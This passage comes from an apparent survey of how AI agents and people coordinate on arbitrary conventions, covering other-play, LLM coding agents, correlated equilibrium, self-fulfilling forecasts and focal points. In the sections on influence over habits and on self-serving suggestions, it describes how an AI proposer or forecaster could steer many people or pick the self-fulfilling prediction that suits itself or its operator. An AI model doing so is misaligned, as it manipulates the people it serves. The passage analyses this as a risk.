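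In Hanabi, agents trained this way averaged 20.92 points with copies of themselves and 20.85 with agents from other training runs. Developers can repeat the procedure, using π₁ as the new π₀, so that agents learn to infer what a sensible partner's actions imply. After four rounds, the scores were 24.10 and 23.76. These agents also averaged 16.76 with a bot that imitated human players, compared with 8.55 for other-play agents.

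Off-belief learning doesn't solve the handover problem, because the person and the robot move at the same time. In a one-step game, off-belief learning is identical to self-play and can settle on either side. Hu and colleagues suggest training as if the players moved one after the other without seeing each other's choices. This gives a unique policy, but the second player assumes that the first acted at random, finds both sides equally good and picks one at random.

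Off-belief learning fails in the lever game. With a random partner, choosing an ordinary lever has an expected reward of 0.1, while choosing the odd one has an expected reward of 0.09. At a low softmax temperature, the second player therefore chooses among the nine ordinary levers. The first player's best response is to do the same, which gives them an expected reward of about 0.11. Off-belief learning is useful for avoiding arbitrary interpretations of past actions, but other-play is better suited to choosing among levers.

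### The need to know the symmetries

Other-play needs a list of symmetries before training starts. A designer can easily write down that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, but may miss symmetries in a kitchen or a workshop. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that discovering symmetries is computationally hard. They avoid the problem by training a series of agents at the same time, each learning to respond to the one below it, and report competitive results in Hanabi.

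*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns the relabellings instead. It searches for ones that turn good joint policies into equally good ones, even if they change other details of the game. For example, matching on one lever might give a reward immediately, while matching on another gives the same reward one step later. Swapping the levers changes when the reward arrives, so it isn't an exact symmetry, but players still have no reason to prefer one lever. Agents trained with these broader symmetries coordinated better with agents from other training runs than agents trained with exact symmetries did.

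*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) describes a method that needs no list of symmetries. It adds an unusually large reward for random behaviour during training, which discourages agents from settling on an arbitrary choice early. When the agent plays, it takes its most probable action. The method greatly improved cross-play, though in some games it can't find the best policy that respects the symmetries.

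### When the symmetry is complete

Even with a perfect list of symmetries, other-play needs an option that stands out from the rest. In the handover example, removing the tray leaves the robot choosing between left and right at random, and half of all handovers fail. Other-play prevents the robot from learning a habit that a stranger doesn't share, but it doesn't give the two of them another way to coordinate.

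People can often solve this problem by watching each other. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) give artificial agents a similar ability. In their test game, two players have seven steps to consider five cards, and then each privately picks one. They succeed if they pick the same card. Each agent sees the colours and positions in a different shuffled arrangement, so other-play agents do no better than chance.

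The new method, MATE, gives each agent a map of where its partner's attention was one step earlier, translated into the agent's own arrangement. It also trains agents to attend to the objects their partners will attend to next. The two agents gradually focus on the same card and then pick it. Agents matched 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% of the time with agents from other runs.

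MATE succeeds because chance breaks the symmetry in each episode and both agents can see the result, so neither needs to prefer a particular card beforehand. Agents that saw their partner's attention but weren't trained to focus on the same objects did no better than chance. Agents trained without shuffled labels matched perfectly with their own partners but only at chance with others.

MATE also gave the best cross-play results in a foraging game and on one kitchen layout in Overcooked V2. During training, it needs a program that identifies relevant objects. Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with artificial partners. Their agents receive each other's attention maps directly, whereas a robot at the bench would have to estimate a person's attention from their eyes and head. The person would also need some visible sign of what the robot was attending to.

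### Conventions formed during play

Some tasks require players to establish a convention while they work. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) includes kitchens in which no fixed policy is enough to coordinate with a stranger. Off-belief learning has particular difficulty here because the agent treats its partner's past actions as random. After five successful handovers on the right, the agent has no more reason to go right than it had at the start.

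An agent can instead learn to accommodate the arbitrary choices that others make. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested this in a game where four agents start together and must reach four different destinations, which can be assigned in 4! = 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with agents from other runs. Kang and colleagues penalised training partners for entering certain states, which made them adopt different routes, and then trained one agent to work with all of them. It scored 982 with copies of itself and 957 across runs. This agent can see where the others are going and respond, so it doesn't need one destination to be uniquely sensible.

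### Language models that invent different conventions

Language models can read a description of a game and reason about what a stranger would do, so they might seem well suited to these problems. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with nine small games. Some models acted as text agents, which choose one action at a time, and others as code agents, which write a policy for both players as a program in a single pass. The researchers prompted the models to aim for high scores with independently developed partners.

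In the game with the cat and the dog, different models playing together as text agents scored well below the 5 points available from removing the barrier. In one failed attempt, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each treated its own interpretation as natural. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made some of them do worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on, whichever pet it saw.

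Code agents often used the order of words or numbers to choose a convention. Some paired "cat" with "light on" because each came first in its list. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they paired "cat" with "light off". Alphabetical order isn't reliable either if developers work in different languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

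Labels can also conflict with payoffs. In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a big red arrow marked a different one. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the better-paying lever, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would have worked if every model had followed it.

Hayler and colleagues propose a short set of principles for all developers to add to their prompts. The principles instruct the model to reject any signal it could replace with an equivalent one and any assignment of roles it could reverse. With these instructions, text agents consistently removed the barrier. The instructions reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2, but helped code agents less. They were also too restrictive in games where players need to form a convention as they go, because the agents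 kept choosing the safe option.

### Coding agents that coordinate

Chirra and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion in a second study in November 2026. They gave language models up to two hours in a programming environment to write a policy, run it, examine the results and revise it. The models could test a policy only with partners they had written in the same session, and they had no access to the internet or the game's source code. Each model had six runs, each starting afresh with a differently worded prompt. The finished programs then played without further help from the language model.

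The table shows average scores in Overcooked V2, calculated from the results for its six layouts. The right-hand column covers the two layouts that require players to form a convention during play.

| Method | All six layouts: own partner / other runs | Two layouts needing new conventions: own partner / other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 / −17 | 170 / −56 |
| Other-play | 142 / 15 | 148 / −7 |
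| GPT-6 Astra, coding agent | 179 / 170 | 188 / 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding agent | 185 / 176 | 203 / 195 |

The programs signalled their intended convention, detected when a partner departed from it and adapted. Programs written by different language models also worked well together.

In Yokai, a cooperative card game, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 across runs on a nine-card version with imperfect memory, and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 6.5. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in a small sample of 25 games. Other-play scored 0 on this version, even with its own training partners.

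Hanabi was harder for the coding agents. Chirra and colleagues tested them with and without a written description of the basic H-group conventions. They then paired the agents with the AH2AC2 bots, which learned from human games, and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that players built to follow the written conventions.

| Method | Own partner | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
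| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, four levels | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The written conventions greatly improved Claude Fable 5.1's score with Will-Hanabi but slightly lowered its score with the bots trained on human games. Those bots learned from people who combine many techniques, so a partner who follows only the basic ones may not play well with them.

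The hybrid is a neural network that learns by self-play, with an extra term that encourages it to choose the same actions as GPT-6 Astra's program. Lerer and Peysakhovich used the same kind of term to guide self-play towards a group's convention, but they drew on observed behaviour rather than a program based on written rules. The hybrid scored highest with both types of human-like bot.

### Why the two studies disagree

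One difference is that Chirra and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, while Hayler and colleagues' main tests of code agents used models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Chirra and colleagues found that weaker models had lower cross-play scores. When they changed the goal to doing well with copies of the same program, the more capable models had larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. Greater ability therefore helps a model coordinate with strangers when that is its goal, but it also makes the model better at inventing specialised conventions.

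Newer models aren't always better at avoiding arbitrary conventions. Hayler and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a text agent in the cat-and-dog game, and it removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2. But as a coding agent in Overcooked V2, the same model averaged 159 across runs, more than ten times the average for other-play.

Being able to revise a program probably explains much of this. Hayler and colleagues' code agents had one attempt and often overlooked unusual cases. A model that can run its program can find these errors, even without a real stranger to test it with. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, wrote alternative partners to test its policy against. Chirra and colleagues' comparison suggests that repeated revision is essential for consistently good cross-play.

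The games also differ in length. In the game with the cat and the dog, Alice has one chance to signal and Bob has one chance to respond, so neither can correct a misunderstanding. Overcooked lasts for hundreds of steps, so a program has time to notice a mismatch and change its behaviour. Success in Overcooked therefore doesn't show that a coding agent would make the right choice in a single handover.

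Shared training data may also have helped the programs agree. Chirra and colleagues checked for memorised solutions and found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts. The coding agents also did well on two newly designed layouts. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but separate runs of a model still share the same general knowledge and the same defaults about what is natural. These help with human partners only to the extent that people share them.

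### What cross-play shows about people

Hu and colleagues called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for coordination with people, and tested it by having 20 members of a board-game club play Hanabi with two bots. People averaged 15.75 points with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. Avoiding arbitrary conventions seems to have helped people, at least in this small sample.

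The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, more than twice its score with people. High-entropy training in the table above shows an even larger gap, with 24.43 across runs and 4.41 with Will-Hanabi. Agents trained by the same method can all learn the same way of playing even if people don't play that way. In games like the lever game, people may also use names, positions and colours that other-play is designed to ignore.

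A low cross-play score is also hard to interpret, because agents can fail together without having conflicting conventions. Gessler and colleagues found that much of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in the original Overcooked game arose because agents encountered unfamiliar situations. They trained agents by self-play from a wider range of starting positions, including some from games between agents from different runs. In one kitchen, this raised the cross-play score from 138 to 193 and the self-play score only from 199 to 200. The agents paired in cross-play had not trained together, so they had no opportunity to agree on a convention.

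A robot can even fail with its own copies and still work well with people. For example, a robot might wait for its partner to extend an arm and then reach to the same side. Two copies of this robot would wait for each other indefinitely, but a person who moves first would succeed every time.

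## The case for having the AI system propose a convention

If a robot waits for its partner to move first, both may end up waiting, because many people would hold on to the tool until they saw where a new robot was reaching. The robot can end the wait by saying "I'll use the right" before either arm moves. Then neither has to guess, and a worker who doesn't care about the side loses nothing by agreeing.

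A proposal also works when the robot has no record of past handovers for inference to use and no option that stands out, such as the tray, for other-play to select. The robot only needs a way to tell the worker what it will do, and the worker needs to expect it to follow through.

### Why a suggestion is worth following

Game theorists analyse suggestions of this kind using correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws a joint strategy from a probability distribution that everyone knows, then recommends to each player their part of that strategy. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Incentive-Compatible AI training Under Renewable-Energy Constraints* (2026) describes the device as a trusted mediator that makes recommendations but doesn't enforce them. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring their recommendation while the others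 follow theirs.

With two players, let χ(a, b) be the probability that the device recommends a to one player and b to the other, and let u be the first player's payoff. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′, the first player must satisfy

Σ χ(a, b) u(a, b) ≥ Σ χ(a, b) u(a′, b),

where the sums run over b. The second player must satisfy the matching condition.

Suppose the device in the handover flips a coin and announces either "both left" or "both right". If it announces "both right" and the robot follows, the worker gets a reward of 1 for going right and 0 for going left. The same reasoning applies to the robot and to the other announcement, so following the announcement is the best reply for both. The worker and robot then match every time and use left and right equally often, which they couldn't do by choosing independently.

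The coin isn't essential, because any lottery over a game's pure equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, as Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) note in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*. A device that always announces "both right" is one such lottery. The worker also doesn't have to trust the robot completely, since following the suggestion is better as long as the robot is more likely than not to do what it said.

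Private recommendations can help when the players' interests partly conflict. In Bone and colleagues' example, each of two players either insists or yields. If one insists and the other yields, they get 17 and 11. If both yield, each gets 14, and if both insist, each gets 2. The device never recommends that both insist, and picks each of the other three outcomes with probability one third. A player who hears "insist" knows that the other heard "yield", and gets 17 by obeying or 14 by disobeying. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to insist or yield, and gets 12.5 on average by obeying or 9.5 by disobeying. Obeying is best in both cases. If the device publicly announced "both yield", each player would do better to insist. (In Bone and colleagues' experiment, people followed about three-quarters of recommendations.)

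Correlated equilibrium explains why the worker should follow the robot's suggestion, but it doesn't determine which side the robot should suggest, because "both left" and "both right" each satisfy its conditions.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A forecast can influence people as a suggestion does. If the robot tells the worker that it expects the next handover to be on the right, the worker has a reason to go right, and the prediction comes true.

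*Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (Geiger, Besserve and colleagues, 2019) studies apps that forecast crowding on roads or in cafeterias. People read the forecast and choose the best time to go, and their choices produce the actual crowding. The paper proves that if the forecast describes the outcome perfectly, people's choices form an equilibrium. Conversely, if an equilibrium is strict, meaning that anyone who switched alone would do worse, some forecast will bring it about. The proof assumes that people trust the forecast, that it tells them everything they need to know about the others, and that no one has private information about anyone else.

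Simply repeating yesterday's outcome can fail badly. Suppose that for every ten extra people in the forecast for noon, ten fewer turn up, and that a forecast of 50 would be correct. A forecast of 70 then brings 30 people. If the app forecasts 30 the next day, 70 people come, and the cycle continues. Geiger and colleagues' main algorithm moves the forecast only part of the way towards the latest outcome:

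new forecast = old forecast + α × (outcome − old forecast).

With α = 0.5, the second forecast is 50, and 50 people come.

This algorithm ran for 35 days in a campus cafeteria with about 400 customers a day, and its forecasts had a mean squared error of 69.6. An average of past days, used for another 35 days, had an error of 74.3. Only 15 to 45 people used the app each day, so this small difference is weak evidence that the forecasts coordinated anyone.

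In the noon example, only one forecast comes true. At the bench, where people want to meet rather than avoid each other, both "left" and "right" do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs once the forecaster has made it. In their example, a newspaper's AI system predicts a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the paper prints a probability p, the true probability becomes

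f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these predictions comes true.

Rewarding the system for accuracy may not settle which self-fulfilling prediction it prints. The logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is the same for 10% and 90%, 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.9 log 0.9, although the bank's customers would much prefer 10%. A forecaster that chooses between such predictions is therefore also proposing an outcome.

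### Who does the proposing

The person can propose the convention instead. In 2023 Hu and Sadigh developed language-instructed reinforcement learning, in which a person describes a convention and training follows it. They tested it on their game of numbers and balls, Say-Select, with the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" for Bob. GPT-J, a small language model, turned the instruction into a probability p_LM(a) for each action a. Bob learned by trial and error to estimate the future reward Q(a), but chose the action with the highest value of

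Q(a) + λ log p_LM(a).

When several codes give the same reward, the second term favours the one in the instruction. All ten training runs converged on the obvious code. The instruction didn't cover when Bob should stop, and picking up a ball without a reward carries a one-point penalty. Training produced a convention for stopping, in which Alice repeats her last number and Bob quits.

Hu and Sadigh also trained Hanabi agents with instructions to treat either colour hints or number hints as signals to play a card. Ten people averaged 18.70 points with an agent whose instruction they had read, 7.80 with one whose instruction they hadn't read, and 9.80 with an agent trained without an instruction. The uninstructed agents had averaged 23.77 with agents from other training runs, so people probably struggled because they didn't understand the convention rather than because the agents lacked skill.

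The researchers wrote these instructions and the participants only read them, so in effect they followed a convention that came with the agent. The experiment therefore supports telling people an AI system's convention at least as much as letting them dictate one.

A person who is indifferent between conventions may also have few instructions to give. In *Efficient Human-AI Coordination via Preparatory Language-based Convention* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT wrote the plan for both players in Overcooked, for example by assigning the onions to the person and the tomatoes to the AI agent. The person could state preferences beforehand, then review the plan and send it back with objections. Across five kitchens, people averaged 268 points with this system in the first round and 269 with the best of three trained agents. In the second round, the averages were 292 and 286. The system's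 advantage was clearer with partners scripted to strongly favor certain jobs, where it scored highest in nine of ten tests.

An AI system can propose a convention through its actions, without using words. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with partners that wait to see what others do. In a kitchen with three possible recipes, the agent learned to pick up an ingredient early, and its partners adopted its recipe in 84% of the episodes it led. When some partners could make only certain recipes, the agent held up an ingredient and watched for a response before committing. In a study with 25 people, pairs delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with this agent and 52.0% with the strongest alternative. At the bench, a robot could similarly extend its arm slightly to the right and pause.

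Taking the lead can help even if every convention has the same payoff. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained an agent with some partners that followed a fixed convention and others that could adapt to several. In a repeated matching game with equal payoffs, the agent's normalised score with adaptive partners was about 86, compared with 72 for the best alternative. With fixed partners, it scored about 1 point less than the best alternative. It had no advantage in an equal-payoff task where agents met at landmarks. In a manufacturing task, however, many agents trained to follow their partners got stuck because each waited for the other to commit.

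### What a proposal gains over T rounds

Suppose a pair will make T handovers, each worth 1 if they match and 0 if they miss. An inferring robot goes to the side it considers more likely and matches the first time with probability p. (Here p is the probability that the robot's best guess is right, whichever side it guesses.) If they miss, the robot moves to the person's side, the person stays there, and all later handovers succeed. The expected total is

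pT + (1 − p)(T − 1) = T − (1 − p).

A proposing robot first pays a message cost c, measured in handovers. The person follows the proposal with probability q. If the person goes elsewhere, the robot yields and stays on the person's side, so the expected total is T − (1 − q) − c. Proposing therefore gains

q − p − c.

The gain doesn't depend on the number of rounds, because either robot loses at most one handover. At a two-sided bench with a stranger, p is 0.5. If q is 0.95 and c is 0.05, proposing a convention gains 0.4 of a handover. With ten slots, p is 0.1 and the gain is 0.8. But if the robot already knows that the workshop has a convention people follow 90% of the time, observing one reach raises p to 0.82 and cuts the gain to 0.08. After two reaches to the same side, the gain is only about 0.01.

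The gain from proposing is larger when a miss is dangerous. If a miss is worth −L instead of 0, the gain is (1 + L)(q − p) − c. With L = 9, proposing to the stranger at the two-sided bench is worth 4.45 handovers. Small gains also add up for a robot that meets many new partners or must settle many separate conventions with one partner.

The result changes if the person doesn't stay put after a miss. Let D be the average number of misses once the first handover has failed, including that one. For a long enough series, proposing gains

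D(q − p) − c.

| What happens after a miss | D | Gain when p = 0.5, q = 0.95, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves and the person stays | 1 | 0.40 |
| Both choose at random until they match | 2 | 0.85 |
| Both switch, following Boutilier's counting rule | 4 | 1.75 |

In the last row, the pair misses twice, then starts again with a random choice and misses two more times on average. A proposal is worth over four times as much here as in the first row because it usually prevents this sequence from starting.

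In practice, people and AI systems may be slow to recover from a misunderstanding. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of language models both developed shared descriptions in a task that involved describing images, but mixed pairs were less accurate and shared fewer words. When its partner was a person, the model also didn't adjust its descriptions based on whether earlier ones had succeeded. A robot that similarly didn't learn from its failures would have a high D, and so more reason to agree on a convention at the start.

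### When the proposal displaces a weak preference

So far the calculation assumes that the person is exactly indifferent. Suppose instead that a fraction h of workers slightly prefer the side that the robot doesn't propose, and that using the wrong side costs them d per handover. Under inference, these workers choose their preferred side and the robot joins them. If they follow a proposal as readily as everyone else and never object, proposing gains

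q − p − c − qhdT.

T now matters because the proposal saves at most one handover, while the discomfort recurs at each one. In the two-sided bench example, the gain before discomfort is 0.4. If a fifth of workers prefer the other side and the awkward reach reduces the value of each handover by 1% for them, the average gain disappears after about 210 handovers. For those workers, it disappears after about 42.

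The robot can limit the loss by asking again later. If it asks after 50 handovers and uncomfortable workers then switch, the average loss from discomfort is about 0.1 of a handover. After subtracting 0.05 for the second message, the gain from the proposal is still about 0.25.

### Influence over people's habits

When people are indifferent between the conventions, a higher q always makes a proposal more valuable. But a high q also means the system can steer people, which may be objectionable even when each suggestion is harmless.

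Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, found that an AI system's supposed predictions can influence people's choices even when they earn less as a result. The four studies, with 1,305 participants in total, used versions of Newcomb's problem. In the main version, participants could take either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always earned $1 more. In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI system had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined the contents.

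The system made no real prediction and recommended nothing. In a later study, it kept the same arbitrary prediction for each person over five rounds, and its average accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The increase came from people for whom it always predicted "both boxes". Taking only Box B earned these people nothing, so they also had a financial reason to switch to taking both boxes.

People can have this influence too. In hypothetical scenarios about jobs and phone data, predictions by human experts shifted choices somewhat more than AI predictions did. But a manufacturer that programs every robot to suggest the right side could set the habit in thousands of workshops, whereas a foreman who suggests it influences only one.

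### False indifference

The robot may also be wrong about who is indifferent, and people's agreement won't necessarily reveal the mistake. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), participants worked with a robot to carry a table through a door in an online simulation. The researchers encouraged participants to prefer one direction of rotation by making it look shorter, although the other gave the robot a better view. When the robot could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", every participant eventually adopted the robot's direction. When it could only act, 60% did.

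Overriding the participants' preference was useful because the robot's direction was better for the team. If the two directions were equally good, the same command would override that preference for no benefit. A reward learner given only the participants' final choices would also have no evidence of what they had originally preferred.

### Suggestions that serve the proposer

Suppose two friends are indifferent between two restaurants and ask an assistant where to meet. The assistant's operator earns a commission from one restaurant, so the assistant always suggests it. The friends lose nothing, but if thousands of pairs ask, the operator decides which restaurant gets their business. When people are indifferent between options, the proposer can pick the one that serves its own ends.

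*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) raises the same concern about AI systems designed only to make predictions. When several predictions would each come true if announced, a capable system could choose the one that suits it, such as the one that makes the world easier to predict. Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities, using a rule that leaves it no choice. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on all or part of it, and the system reports the smallest such set. Because this set can omit some self-fulfilling predictions, Heitzig also offers a version that includes them all.

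Reporting the set of acceptable conventions removes the system's discretion but doesn't coordinate anyone. If a robot says "left and right would both work," it still hasn't settled which side each arm should take. The simplest solution is for the robot to ask the worker, "Left or right?" Answering takes a moment's thought, and the order of the options may still influence the choice. If the worker doesn't want to choose, the robot can flip a coin and announce the result, which the worker has the same reason to follow as any other public recommendation.

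The robot can also disclose that the options are equal by saying, "Either side works for me. Shall we use the right?" The worker's reason to agree is that the robot will be on the right, so admitting that the right is no better doesn't weaken it. Claims of superior knowledge can backfire. In another version of Nikolaidis and colleagues' experiment, the robot said "I think I know the best way of doing the task", and several participants doubted it. That claim was true, but if the two sides are equally good, it would be false as well as unpersuasive.

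Finally, the robot can yield at any sign of a preference. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' pilot studies, some people wanted to impose their own way of working, and they lost trust in a robot that never adapted. A later robot from the same group estimated how willing each person was to change and gave way to those who insisted. It had a reason to persist at first because its direction was better, but when the options are equally good, a robot can give way at once. It should then announce the change, for example by saying "Left, then", and keep to the left. Otherwise a polite worker may move back to the right just as the robot moves to the left.

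## How people settle on one option among equals

When neither the robot nor the worker can make a proposal, they have to choose the same side independently. People are often good at this. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described informal trials in which people had to meet somebody in New York without agreeing on a place. The most common answer was Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an option a focal point and wrote that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key". People converge on a focal point without communicating because it stands out to all of them, even if it is no better than the alternatives.

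If people choose predictably among equally good options, a robot could use focal points to meet strangers more often than it would by chance. Even then, whether a reward learner should treat those choices as preferences depends on whether people are indifferent between the options or prefer the one they choose.

### Why payoffs cannot choose between equals

Some game theorists have tried to predict from the payoffs alone which equilibrium players will reach. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) uses two criteria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In a game with two options and the same payoffs for both players, the risk-dominant option is the one that earns more on average against a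 partner who is equally likely to choose either.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance can favor different options. In Lewis's variant of the handover table, matching on the first option is payoff-dominant because it yields 3 instead of 1. But a player who chooses that option and fails to match gets −26, so its expected payoff against a partner who flips a coin is (3 − 26)/2 = −11.5. The second option's expected payoff is 0.5, so it is risk-dominant.

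In the original handover, neither criterion favors left or right. Matching on either side gives a payoff of 1, and against a partner who flips a coin, each side has an expected payoff of 0.5. No other rule based only on payoffs could choose between them, because swapping left and right leaves the payoff table unchanged. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, note that under Harsanyi and Selten's theory, perfectly rational players with n equal options would match with probability 1/n. They add that payoff dominance is itself unexplained, because a player has reason to choose the better option only if they expect their partner to choose it, and the partner is in the same position.

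### The coordination index

Schelling also asked people to call heads or tails, with a prize only if they matched their partner. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. Researchers summarise such results with the coordination index, the probability that two different people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If N people answered and mⱼ of them chose option j, the index is

c = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

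For Schelling's question this is

(36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1,290 / 1,722 ≈ 0.75.

If people chose by flipping a coin, the index would be about 0.5. To compare tasks with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options, so that 1 means no better than chance. The normalised score for heads or tails is 1.5, out of a maximum of 2.

The index measures how well a group coordinates, but not how its members do it. People might have chosen heads because they liked it, because they expected others to like it, or because they were looking for a rule that both players could follow.

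### Two explanations of focal points

Cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. Level-0 players pick whatever appeals to them, without thinking about their partner. An option that appeals to many of them has primary salience. Level-1 players choose what they expect level-0 players to pick, and an option that attracts them for this reason has secondary salience. Players at higher levels respond to what they expect players at all lower levels to pick.

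This process can turn a faint inclination into a strong regularity. Suppose that 60% of level-0 workers reach right when nothing depends on it. A level-1 worker who knows this reaches right every time, and so do workers at higher levels. If a fifth of the workers are at level 0, the share reaching right is

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%,

and two random workers match about 85% of the time. If everybody had picked as level-0 workers do, they would have matched 52% of the time.

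Team reasoning starts from the question "What should we do?" A person who reasons this way looks for the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it, and then does their own part. One of the tasks that Bardsley and Ule discuss asks people to match on a car maker from Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. If both players follow the rule "choose a luxury brand", they match a third of the time. If they follow the rule "choose the ordinary brand", they match every time. Ford is therefore the best choice for the pair, even if nobody would pick it when choosing alone. (The odd lever in the lever game is attractive for the same reason.)

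The two theories predict different choices when the most popular option isn't the most distinctive one. With only two equal options, though, neither is more distinctive than the other. Bardsley and Ule conclude that team reasoning can't break the tie in such games, which leaves psychological salience to explain why people choose heads over tails. At a bench with two sides, the pair likewise needs one side to stand out, for instance because most people are right-handed.

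### Picking, guessing and coordinating

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) compared what people choose alone with what they choose when they need to match someone. When asked to name a number, people most often chose 1 if they had to match a partner, but not if they could name any number they liked. The people trying to match were evidently not just reporting a favourite number, or simply choosing the number that others would most often name freely, as level-1 players in a cognitive hierarchy model would. For other questions, a cognitive hierarchy model fitted the answers well.

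In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues tested the two theories against each other, with one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham. Each experiment had three groups. Pickers chose whichever option they liked, guessers tried to predict a picker's choice, and coordinators tried to match one another. If coordinators reason as level-1 players do, their choices should resemble the guessers'. If they use team reasoning, they should move towards whichever option is distinctive.

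Some of the tasks used short lists of words. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, describe one from each city:

| City | Options | Guessers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid | 17% chose Mannheim | 44% chose Mannheim |
| Nottingham | Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague, Rome | 51% chose Paris | 61% chose Paris |

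Each list contained four capitals and one other town. In Amsterdam, coordinators chose the non-capital far more often than guessers did, as team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham, most coordinators ignored the non-capital, Calais, and chose the city that guessers also favoured, which fits cognitive hierarchy theory.

Other tasks used numbers, such as (10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7), and paid each player the number they matched on. If nothing distinguishes the three 10s, players who each choose one at random match a third of the time and earn 3.33 on average, whereas players who both choose 9 earn 9. Under team reasoning, both players should therefore choose 9. A level-1 player who expects level-0 players to go for a 10 should choose a 10 too, because choosing 9 would earn nothing. Bardsley and Ule report that in a shorter version of the task, (10, 10, 10, 9), the most common choice was 9.

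Bardsley and Ule point out that a cognitive hierarchy can produce the same answer as team reasoning if people first group the options, so this evidence for team reasoning is weaker than it looks. Suppose a player sees the shorter task as a choice between "a 10" and "the 9", and expects the partner to choose either with equal probability. Choosing a 10 is then worth ½ × 3.33 = 1.67, and choosing the 9 is worth ½ × 9 = 4.5. The player therefore chooses the 9 without considering what would be best for the pair.

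Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people adapt their reasoning to the situation, and they took the results from both cities as a sign of skill. But the two experiments used different lists, so the participants' backgrounds are only one possible reason for the difference. Paris may stand out among European capitals more than any city on the Amsterdam list does. To rule this out, an experiment would have to vary how famous the options are while keeping the participants the same.

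### When famous options get in the way

Gneezy and Rottenstreich ran such an experiment with students at the University of California, San Diego. Each set of options contained two American presidents and one Chinese city, so the city was always the odd one out. Some names were well known and others obscure. Participants received the options on cards and shuffled them, so they couldn't coordinate by choosing the first one. The experiment included picking, guessing and coordinating tasks, plus a fourth in which two people earned $5 if they both selected the option that an earlier participant had judged different from the others.

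The table shows how many people chose the city in each task.

| Options | Picking | Guessing | Coordinating | Finding the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Washington, Lincoln, Shanghai | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% |
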